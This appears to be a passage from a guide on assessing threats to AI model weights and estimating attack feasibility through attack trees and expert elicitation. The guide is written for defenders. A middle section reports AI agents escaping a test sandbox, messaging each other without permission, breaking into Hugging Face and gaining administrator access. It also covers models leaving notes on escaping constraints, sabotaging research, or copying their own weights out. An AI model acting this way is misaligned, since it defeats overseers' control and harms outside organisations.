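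Once it has chosen, the developer can write a design basis threat, a stated description of the attacker that the protection system must be able to defeat. The idea comes from nuclear security, where the people who plan fences and guard forces need to know how many attackers to expect, with what equipment and how much inside help. One for model weights might read:

In one attack scenario, ten experienced professionals have six months and $1 million to steal a company's model weights. They know which software the company uses, and they have help from an employee who can run experiments on the weights but can't approve a transfer. They want a copy they can run, and they want the theft to go unnoticed for a month.

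The budget and numbers fit OC3. The example also gives RAND's crime syndicate an insider, because a syndicate with $1 million can try to pay an employee to help.

A description like this gives engineers a fixed target and testers a standard for pass or fail, but defenders may prepare only for what it describes. To meet the example, the developer could require two people to approve every transfer of the weights. Two corrupt employees with the right permissions would defeat that rule, but nobody would have checked for this because the description includes only one corrupt employee. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the defences and can save money by describing a weaker attacker.

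One remedy is to treat the description as a minimum and vary it slightly, for example by assuming two insiders, or a year instead of six months. If a small change takes the defence from passing clearly to failing completely, the people who approve the assessment should know. They should also know who wrote the description and whether that person's budget depended on it.

### The 38 attack vectors

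The next step is to work out what these attackers might do. RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, mainly from published literature and experts' suggestions, and sorted them into nine categories, which the table describes in plain language.

| Category | Attack vectors |
| --- | --- |
| **Running unauthorised code** (4) | Flaws that the target hasn't patched although a patch exists; reported flaws without a complete patch; individual zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about); zero-days in bulk |
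| **Compromising existing credentials** (4) | Social engineering, meaning the manipulation of staff; guessing or cracking passwords; exposed credentials; turning limited access into wider access |
| **Undermining the access control system** (4) | Flaws in encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; flaws in the system's code; secrets on which a security protocol depends |
| **Bypassing the main security system** (3) | Mistakes in configuration; extra, less secure copies; alternative, less secure ways of logging in |
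| **AI-specific vectors** (5) | Existing flaws in machine learning software and hardware; deliberate compromise of their supply chain; prompts that cause a model to run code; extraction of weights from a model's answers; distillation |
| **Nontrivial access to data or networks** (3) | Digital access to isolated networks; side channels, such as sound or power use that reveals information; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
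| **Unauthorised physical access** (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere; getting past physical access controls; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
| **Supply chain attacks** (3) | Services and equipment the company uses; outside code and infrastructure in its software; vendors with access to information |
| **Human intelligence** (5) | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation has approved |

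RAND included an attack vector if it met any one of three conditions: the researchers had found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or several experts testified to real uses for which there was no public evidence. Several of the AI-specific vectors qualified under the second condition, and a few advanced techniques that some states use qualified under the third.

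This is a sensible rule for a list meant to persuade people to spend money, since it keeps out most speculation. It also limits the list to what has already happened or what most experts expect, so it excludes a technique that one expert foresees and the others doubt, however serious it would be.

RAND listed only techniques that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights or help get them out. It didn't separately assess attackers' skill at combining these techniques, though many real attacks depend on the combination. In the LastPass breach, which RAND cites, attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. The attackers then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the password to reach sensitive company material. A security team that looked only at the company's own machines would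 have missed the first step.

It is quicker to build scenarios backwards from the attacker's goal than to check every combination of attack vectors. With 38 vectors, there are 38 × 37 × 36 = 50,616 ordered sequences of three different ones. Most make no sense, but finding the ones that do would take far too long.

### A small attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top. It splits the goal into ways of achieving it, then splits those into steps. Some branches are alternatives, while others require the attacker to complete every step. Here is an attack tree for a fictional developer.

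**Goal: obtain a copy of the weights that runs.** Any one of three routes is enough:

- **The main store.** The thief must (A) use an account that can read the weights, (B) get a second person's approval and (C) send the files out over the company's network.
- **A forgotten backup.** The thief must (D) gain access to the backup and (C) send the files out over the company's network.
- **A customer's copy.** The thief must (E) get into the customer's systems and (F) send the files out over the customer's network.

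In logical form:

Success = (A and B and C) or (D and C) or (E and F)

The backup lets a thief skip the approval rule, so strengthening that rule protects only one route. Step C occurs in two of the three routes. If the developer can reliably block C, and the customer can reliably block either E or F, all three routes are closed. An analyst can reach this conclusion without probabilities, but can attach them to the steps if they are available.

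The tree is only as complete as its branches, and the vector list is useful for checking them. Going through the nine categories one at a time, an assessor would reach physical access and notice that someone could carry a storage drive out of the building. That person would have to (G) remove the drive and (H) obtain the key that decrypts it:

Success = (A and B and C) or (D and C) or (E and F) or (G and H)

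Blocking C and E no longer closes every route. A network control looked decisive in the original tree because everyone who drew it had been thinking about networks.

Trees also go out of date, so someone has to redraw them when the developer deletes the backup or gives a new customer a copy. They don't show how an attacker who fails at step B might look for another route, so the assessor needs to think about the order in which a real attacker would try things.

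### Planning the attack from the other side

Defenders who draw attack trees tend to begin with the systems they know. In creative scenario generation, which the National Research Council committee recommended for nuclear weapons sites in 2011, people plan the attack themselves. A developer could give several small teams the same description of an attacker and have each write a plan, including what the attacker would do if a step failed. The teams should get only the information that such an attacker could obtain. They should also include people outside security, because someone who hires staff or manages a data centre will know of weaknesses that a software engineer doesn't.

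Suppose a team playing the ten professionals from the design basis threat reads that a hospital group runs the developer's model on its own machines. The team concludes that the hospital group is probably easier to break into than the developer. It drops its plan to approach an employee at the developer, because doing so would add risk for no benefit. The developer now has a scenario in which nearly all its internal controls are irrelevant. This kind of scenario has some precedent in the Mistral leak, which came from a customer's employee.

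Attackers can also exploit how people act under pressure. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service, expecting staff to connect repair equipment to a normally isolated system. A diagram of the system's normal operation would not show this connection.

The committee advised nuclear sites to track what an adversary could find out about them, and an AI developer can keep a similar record. Job advertisements may reveal which cloud provider it uses, and a conference talk may include details of how it stores checkpoints. Former employees may know who can approve emergency access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may also be able to infer part of a model's architecture from its published test results, answers and response times. The assessor should record what an attacker could conclude from each item. The developer can then stop publishing the information or,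 if it is already public, assume in every scenario that the attacker has it.

The main danger in listing scenarios is that assessors will think a vivid attack is more likely than a dull one. A staged emergency will hold a meeting's attention better than an unpatched laptop, regardless of which is more likely. Turning each scenario into branches of the attack tree helps because assessors can then compare the steps each attack requires.

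### Searching for what is missing

RAND warns that its list is incomplete. It assumes that security experts don't yet know some attack vectors, particularly ones that states use, and that capable attackers have some of these. There is a precedent in differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers. It became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it then.

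A developer can account for attack techniques it has never heard of by writing scenarios that begin after the technique has worked, such as one in which an attacker already has an administrator's account. RAND similarly says that at SL3 defenders must assume attackers have unexpected access or capabilities. This method works quite well for unknown ways of getting past one layer, but less well for an unknown technique that defeats several layers at once. Some scenarios should therefore start with two controls already defeated.

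Two teams working separately can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose one team lists 20 scenarios and the other 15, with 10 in common, so that together they have 25. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the scenarios there are to find, the total is:

20 ÷ (10 ÷ 15) = 30

About five scenarios are therefore missing. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every scenario was equally easy to think of, and neither is quite true. Colleagues with similar training will find the same obvious attacks and miss the same unusual ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An estimate of five is a good reason to keep looking, and even an estimate of zero wouldn't show that the list is complete.

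Outsiders can help find scenarios that everyone involved has missed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues showed their draft to the experts who had helped them and sought comments from people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. They asked specifically about missing or redundant attack vectors. A developer that doesn't want to share its full assessment can still show outsiders the list of scenarios without the results.

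### Stolen methods and sabotaged training

A list made for weight theft has predictable gaps. One is the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their list for these in July 2026, with 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new:

- people outside the company watching or listening to its staff
- surveillance inside the company
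- someone looking over an employee's shoulder
- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, or coaxing insights out of staff in conversation
- poisoned training data that leads a model to collect secrets or send them out

The inventory of assets also has to include people and conversations alongside files, because a single method may exist in code, in a design document and in several researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest asking how complex an insight is and how many staff need it for their work. A trick that can be explained in two sentences and that fifty engineers use every day will be very hard to keep secret.

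The new list of vectors supplements the 2024 list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues required each vector to bring an attacker closer to the insights, be feasible, need its own security measures, be distinct enough for professionals to tell it apart from the others, and either differ from the 2024 vectors or need some modification for insights. The last condition may explain why their table has no separate entries for distillation or password guessing, which are both on the 2024 list. Their framework assumes that a developer is already protecting its weights, so a developer that wants to protect both weights and insights needs both lists.

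Sabotage needs its own list because both of these lists are about theft. An assessor could start a new tree with the goal "the finished model behaves in a way the developer didn't intend, and nobody notices before release." The main branches would be changes to the training data, the training code, the saved weights and the tests meant to reveal a problem. The last branch is easy to forget because test results don't look like an asset anyone would attack.

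The saboteur might be a model already deployed inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model that writes research code could falsify figures, bury inconvenient results or lead researchers towards dead ends. Researchers would struggle to catch this because they don't know in advance what their experiments should show. The evidence that it has happened is thin. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. That would be an attempt to evade control rather than to sabotage an experiment. The scenario still belongs on the list, because models now write much of the code at some developers and the assessor can check what would happen if that code were wrong.

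### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of completeness

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. As OpenAI (2026) first described it, the models got online anyway and sought solutions to the test in Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it "end to end" to an autonomous AI agent system five days before OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own.

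OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity. Agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. Many were stuck on tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some already had a correct answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring system would reject it.

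The incident is a fair test of whether a list made in 2024 would have led an assessor to a serious attack in 2026.

| Part of the incident | Would the 2024 list have prompted it? |
| --- | --- |
| Using previously unknown software flaws | Yes, under running unauthorised code |
| Using credentials that people had left exposed | Yes, under compromising existing credentials |
| Turning limited access into wider access | Yes, in the same category |
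| Starting inside a test environment | Partly: the five environments include research and internal deployment, but not testing as a separate item |
| The developer's own model as the attacker | No: the nearest match is a human insider in OC3 |
| Many agents pooling their work without permission | No |
| Another company as the victim | No: the list concerns theft of the developer's own weights |

The list contains most of the techniques, but it would not by itself have suggested this attacker or victim. An imaginative assessor could have identified both by treating the model as an insider and asking what it could reach from the test environment. But operational capacity classes measure attackers in people, months and dollars, which poorly suit a large group of agents that work without rest. The motive was to pass a test, which few people who write scenarios about spies and criminals would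 have guessed.

The 2024 report set out to cover weight theft, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. The 2026 list comes closer. It warns that AI systems can themselves become attack vectors, but its examples are an internal assistant that shows staff information they shouldn't see and a model that an adversary has poisoned. Neither example involves a model that breaks out in pursuit of its own task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the list on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure.

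The incident is also relevant to weight theft, because by 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached secrets for its cloud systems. OpenAI reports no theft of weights, but it quarantined the main model's weights and said it was further restricting access to weights in general. Transformer describes a worse case that researchers at frontier companies are trying to prevent, in which a model copies its own weights to a server outside the company's control.

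That case shows a mistake in the statement at the start of the procedure, "Nobody outside the company obtains a copy of the weights that they can run", which assumes that the thief is a person and that somebody outside receives the files. A model that copied itself to a rented server might not violate the statement until someone found the server. "No usable copy of the weights leaves the company's control" covers this case, as well as copies taken by a spy or leaked by a careless researcher.

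OpenAI had evidence for the missing scenario about six weeks before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know the message system existed or how significant the communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. When a supposedly isolated agent gets online, an assumption in the assessment has failed. Whoever sees it should be able to add a scenario that day, starting with an agent on the internet and working out what it could do next.

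## Asking experts how feasible each attack is

After listing the possible attacks, the assessor has to judge whether a given attacker could carry out each one. If the developer's own records don't answer this, the assessor has to ask people who know how such attacks work. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining their judgements. The main public example for model weights is the exercise behind RAND's 2024 report, which rated 38 attack vectors for five classes of attacker, giving 190 feasibility scores.

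### How RAND obtained its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialise in information security
- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 experts on insider threats

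More than half of the experts (18) worked, or had worked, at the kind of company whose security was being assessed. They know the systems best, but some may have a stake in how vulnerable those systems appear. The six government staff were the most likely to know of state operations that never became public.

The researchers began with informal interviews in which they asked about attack vectors, defences and whom else to talk to, changing the wording to suit the conversation and sometimes skipping questions. They then asked experts to rate the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5, drew up tentative scores, asked the experts to correct them and repeated the process. Finally, they held workshops where experts could argue about the scores in person.

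Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. That is a good way to find large errors without wasting their time. But someone who sees a tentative 3 before forming an opinion will tend to stay near 3, a bias that psychologists call anchoring. An expert's silence about a score could mean agreement or ignorance. If each of the 32 experts had commented on ten vectors, the average vector would have had about eight comments, and the obscure ones probably fewer.

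Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't calculate an average and instead used what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of the opinions. It also disregarded claims that evidence contradicted, such as that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had carried it out several times. This rule mostly corrects underestimates of feasibility, because a known case can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, but evidence that an intelligence service can't do something is very hard to find. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has found a case of that class of attacker carrying out the attack.

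### What a score means

Each score stands for a range of probabilities: 1 is up to 20 per cent, 2 is 20 to 40, 3 is 40 to 60, 4 is 60 to 80, and 5 is over 80. The table shows some of RAND's scores.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unpatched flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
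| Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

RAND gave the experts a definition so that they would all be answering the same question. A score is the rough likelihood that an attack succeeds under these conditions:

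- **Attempts:** a single operation.
- **Attacker:** whichever actor in the class is most capable of this particular attack.
- **Target:** an average technology company with only ubiquitously available security, equivalent to SL1. If the attack is aimed at a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the company has that defence.
- **Success:** the attack directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps remain. Running code on a random employee's device with no useful permissions doesn't count.
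- **What the likelihood covers:** the weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so, given the cost and risk, if stealing the weights requires it.

The under-20 and over-80 per cent figures that RAND's press release gave for flaws in machine learning software and hardware correspond to the 1 and the 5 in the table. They are the chances of getting closer to the weights at a weakly defended company, not of stealing them. A developer at SL3 would need to consider what its extra defences would change before applying the figures to itself.

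The scores are also hard to combine, because RAND's definition of exploiting a weakness includes the ability to carry out any other attacks that must come first. If an OC2 attacker has a 70 per cent chance of tricking an employee and a 50 per cent chance of then widening the access, the 50 per cent should already reflect the difficulty of getting in. Multiplying the two to get a 35 per cent chance of doing both would count that difficulty twice.

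The condition that scores reflect the most capable actor in a class matters most for OC3, which contains both crime syndicates and insiders. A syndicate may be the strongest OC3 attacker for one vector and a senior researcher for the next, so the OC3 column as a whole can describe an attacker stronger than any real OC3 attacker. A note under RAND's table instead refers to "a single arbitrary actor" in the class, which would call for lower scores. The definition is a better guide than the note because it is more detailed and the experts had it when they gave their scores.

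A score of 1 covers attacks whose chance of success per attempt ranges from nearly zero to almost 20 per cent. An attack with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. At 19 per cent per attempt, that chance is 88 per cent. RAND's description of vectors with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" fits the first attack but is badly wrong for the second if attackers keep trying.

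The scores date from 2024. RAND used an asterisk to mark seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific ones. It did not mark zero-days, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used previously unknown software flaws. An amateur could not have used the internal OpenAI model behind that attack, but an assessor should check whether amateurs now have tools that make the OC1 score of 1 too low.

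### One attempt and five attempts

RAND warns that several attempts are more likely to succeed than one. How much more likely depends on why a single attempt would fail. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success, at the border between scores 1 and 2, and attackers try it five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.328 = 67 per cent

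Now suppose the attack depends on a particular flaw in the company's login system. There is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw is present, and if it is, the attack always works. The first attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, as before. If it fails, the flaw isn't there and four more attempts will fail too, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts is still 20 per cent.

Real attacks often fall somewhere in between. If the flaw has a 40 per cent chance of being present, and each attempt works half the time when it is, five attempts give:

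0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 39 per cent

| Why an attempt might fail | One attempt | Five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad luck, independent each time | 20% | 67% |
| The flaw may be absent, and each attempt works half the time if it is present | 20% | 39% |
| The flaw may be absent, and every attempt works if it is present | 20% | 20% |

All three attacks would get the same RAND score. An assessor who needs to know the risk over a year should therefore ask separately how likely the weakness is to exist and how often an attempt would succeed if it did. The developer may be able to answer the first question by inspecting its own systems.

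Attempts are also more independent when they are spread over time. Five attempts in one week probably target the same software, but over a year the software changes, and a flaw that was absent in January may be present in June. Bribery attempts are closer to independent if each one targets a different employee, although one employee who reports an approach can put the rest on guard.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

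The experts gave fairly similar answers about ordinary digital attacks: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access control and bypassing the main security system. Their answers varied widely on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains and nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes wiretaps and isolated systems. Opinions were especially mixed on side channels and direct access to zero-days at scale. Most experts agreed that they were very uncertain about AI-specific attacks.

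The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The scale may explain part of this agreement. For amateurs, 28 of the 38 vectors have a score of 1, and experts will choose 1 whether they think an attack has a 2 per cent or a 15 per cent chance of success. Public evidence probably explains more of it, since criminals' attacks appear in court cases and incident reports far more often than state operations do.

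These two kinds of disagreement overlap in the vectors that separate states from criminals. Nine vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. (RAND counts eight, perhaps because it leaves out military takeover, which rises above 1 only at OC5.) Four of the nine are physical attacks, two are human intelligence, one is side channels and one is extracting weights from a model's answers. The ninth, deliberate backdoors in the access control system, is the only one from a category on which the experts largely agreed. Anyone who uses the scores to decide what extra protection is needed against states is therefore relying mostly on the most disputed numbers.

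The general conclusion about states holds despite this disagreement. Twenty of the 38 vectors have a score of 5 for OC5. Seven of those remain after removing direct access to zero-days at scale and every vector in the categories where opinions varied or were very uncertain. These seven include social engineering, exposed credentials and less secure copies of the data. An average technology company would therefore be very exposed to an OC5 operation even if the experts were wrong about side channels and armed break-ins. The disagreement matters more to a developer that has already defended against the common attacks and is deciding whether to pay for shielding against leaked radio signals.

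For such a developer, low scores for states deserve more suspicion than high ones. RAND reports that even some senior security experts are unaware of certain offensive tools or presume them infeasible. Experts may also judge an attack by its full price, say $500,000 to buy or develop a way of breaking into a web browser. A state that has already developed the tool pays much less to use it again, so these experts will underestimate how willing the state is to use it.

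### Delphi

RAND's rounds of feedback resemble the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with reasons, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity keeps senior experts from swaying the others by rank. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, used a Delphi study for its estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime.

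RAND's procedure was looser. Experts chose which scores to comment on, and they met in workshops, where junior people may defer to senior ones. But in conversation people can also discover that they have been answering different questions. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested a version of Delphi that includes discussion, using questions about natural resource management. Pooled group judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and the Delphi step removed ambiguities in wording and improved the estimates further.

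This supports asking a group and letting its members revise. But a Delphi study can increase agreement without improving accuracy. If five experts say 10 per cent and a sixth says 70 because of a secret operation that she can't describe, she has a reason to lower her answer when she sees the group's summary, while the others have little reason to raise theirs. The final answers will look more reliable because they are closer together, even though the group has lost its best information.

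### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of checking the experts, known as the classical model. Besides the questions that the assessor wants answered, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose true values the assessor knows or will soon learn. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each question, every expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time.
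2. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the stated probabilities fit the true values of the calibration questions.
3. The analyst also scores informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and combines the two scores into a weight.
4. The analyst uses the weights to combine the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter.

Suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions and the true value falls outside their 90 per cent range five times. If the expert were well calibrated, five or more misses would occur only about one time in 600, so this expert would get very little weight. An expert who gave very wide ranges would miss less often but score badly on informativeness.

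Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies done since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using about 80 per cent of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. The weighted combination scored higher than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of a result at least that good would be about one in five million. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges. Statistical accuracy was slightly worse with the weighted combination, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

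Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues tested whether such differences could be luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel and comparing the shuffled panels with the real ones. Performance varied far more between experts in the real panels than chance could plausibly produce. Giving every expert equal weight makes no use of these differences.

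Their results also bear on how to average. Suppose one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and contains nothing that either expert thought likely. Combining the two distributions keeps both possibilities. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Over all the studies, typical errors were about a third smaller when analysts combined distributions with equal weights than when they averaged medians, and about two-fifths smaller with performance weights. (Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46 and 65 per cent, but those figures are how much larger the error is when analysts average the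 medians.)

RAND's "center of mass" has a similar weakness. A score of 3 could mean that everyone thought the chance was about 50 per cent, or that half thought it was 10 per cent and half thought it was 90 per cent. In the first case there may be little more to learn from the experts, but in the second the developer should find out why they disagree.

Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the classical model "fairly demanding", and good calibration questions are hard to write. The model has some precedent in computer security. A list of publications by Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, includes a 2012 study on quantifying information security risks. As calibration questions, a developer could ask how many of 1,000 employees entered a password in the last phishing exercise, or how many days it took to install a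 certain urgent patch on 90 per cent of servers. These questions would be a fair test only for people who haven't seen the results.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol adds discussion to private estimates. Its name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. As described by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, it works like this:

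1. **Investigate.** Experts clarify what the question means, research it and give a first estimate in private.
2. **Discuss.** They see how their estimates compare, then share evidence and question each other's reasoning with a facilitator's help. They don't have to reach a consensus.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second, final estimate in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

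For the probability of a single event, experts give their lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. For quantities, they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. A question for a weight security assessment might read:

Imagine 100 companies with our access controls. At each one, an OC3 group spends six months trying to bribe an employee who can run experiments on the weights. At how many of the companies does the group gain use of that employee's account? Give the lowest and highest plausible numbers, and your best guess.

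Most people find it easier to count companies than to judge an abstract probability. The question also specifies the attacker, the time limit and the meaning of success, which experts might otherwise imagine differently. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background data until after the first round so that experts don't anchor on it.

The protocol grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, and its creators tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The results supported using diverse groups and discussion. They also showed that past performance on similar questions can identify the most valuable experts. Earlier research in conservation had found that nobody could tell in advance which experts would be reliable. An AI developer recruiting a panel should therefore seek variety and include some test questions, and shouldn't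 assume that the most senior person will give the best estimates.

IDEA is cheaper than gathering everyone for face-to-face interviews because experts can do all of it remotely. Hemming and colleagues still allow two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation, and they advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions a day face to face. At 20 a day, each expert would have needed nearly ten days to give all 190 of RAND's scores, which helps explain why RAND let people choose what to comment on. A developer that wants careful estimates should elicit a dozen that affect its spending and use RAND's scores as a rough guide to the rest.

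### When the true answers are secret

Assessors turn to experts when they lack data, so they usually lack the data to check the experts too, as the article *Expert Elicitation* points out. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, acknowledge that a true test on new questions is rarely possible. Their test on 49 studies shows that people who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on others. Whether they also do well on the questions a study was meant to answer depends on how similar the two sets of questions are.

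How well calibration questions test an expert's judgment about weight security depends on the attacker. For OC1 and OC2, the calibration questions can closely resemble the real ones, because the developer can count phishing failures and late patches. For OC4 and OC5, an expert who predicts phishing rates well may know nothing about how intelligence services place agents in companies. Old espionage cases that are now public provide some test questions, but an expert who has learned from those cases could score well and still underestimate what an undetected service can do.

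A government could do better by running the exercise with cleared experts and using secret cases as calibration questions. It could then give developers the estimates without the cases. The developers would have to trust the estimates, though they could still ask how many calibration questions there were and how the experts scored on them.

Without such help, a developer can at least ask each expert what their estimate is based on. Suppose four experts put the chance that an OC4 operation succeeds with a side-channel attack at 10, 10, 15 and 80 per cent. The average is about 29 per cent, a score of 2, but the developer's decision should depend on the basis for the fourth figure. If the fourth expert has seen such an operation succeed against a similar target, the developer should probably plan for 80 per cent. If that expert has only read about a laboratory demonstration, the lower figures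 may be more accurate. An official who can't discuss a case may still be able to say whether they would spend their own budget on defending against that kind of attack.

The developer should record the source of each expert's knowledge beside their estimate. It can also have the experts predict results it will soon learn, such as how many days the next test team will need to reach a training cluster. Over a few years, these predictions would show whose judgement to trust on attacks that the developer can test, but they would be much weaker evidence of who is right about OC5.

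## Building a numerical estimate where one is justified

An expert's answer usually concerns one step of an attack, so estimating the risk of the whole attack means combining several answers. This is worth doing only when the question is specific enough to support a numerical estimate, for instance when both the attacker and the system are specified. The most detailed public procedure comes from SaferAI, which published a method and nine worked risk models in December 2025. These estimate the harm that attackers do with AI's help, not the chance that someone steals an AI model's weights, so a developer can borrow much of the procedure but none of the figures.

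### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a version of the risk formula that splits the threat term in two. For cyber crime it reads:

Expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

Analysts fill in the formula once for a world without AI and again for attackers who use it. There are six steps:

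1. **Define the scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. This gave 560 combinations for cyber crime, from which they keep a few that are common, plausible and likely to change with AI.
2. **Break each scenario into parameters.** These are the four terms of the formula, with P(success) split further into the steps an attacker has to complete.
3. **Set a baseline without AI.** Analysts estimate each parameter from incident reports, statistics and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews the result.
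4. **Choose indicators.** An indicator is a measurement of an AI system that serves as indirect evidence about a parameter. SaferAI used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run on each new system.
5. **Map the indicators to the parameters.** Experts consider a benchmark task and estimate what the parameter would be if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI could do more than nine times in ten. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty.
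6. **Aggregate.** A computer draws a value for each parameter from the experts' ranges and works out the formula. It does this many times, which gives a spread of possible annual losses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 60 groups, five attempts, 8 per cent and $2.2 million, the expected harm rises to $52.8 million a year. That is 2.6 times the baseline, although no single term has risen by more than 60 per cent. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who sets all four terms 25 per cent too high will get a total 2.4 times the correct figure.

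An expert's best guess can't go straight into the formula, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value and the formula needs an average. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the average as:

Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The computer fits the lowest and highest values to the expert's stated range. If the most likely damage is $1 million, the lowest is $0.5 million and the highest is $12 million, the mean is $2.75 million. In each draw, the computer takes all the values from the same expert. If it mixed experts within a draw, one expert's pessimism about a step would often cancel another's optimism about the next, and the total would look more certain than it is.

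Analysts have to decide how finely to split an attack into steps. A narrow question is easier to answer and to match with a benchmark, but experts who answer a broad question can allow for routes that nobody has written down, which a detailed breakdown leaves out. Two experts may also picture different versions of the same narrow step, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. Analysts can easily check the result by asking the same experts to estimate the total directly. If their answer is far from the calculated one, the formula may have left out something they had in mind, such as the extra attackers that a profitable crime attracts.

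To test their review process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities to check. They had falsified three of them and written false reasons to match. He objected to all three. This is decent evidence that he was reading critically, but a test with one reviewer and three planted errors can't show how many smaller mistakes would get through.

### The Cybench pilot

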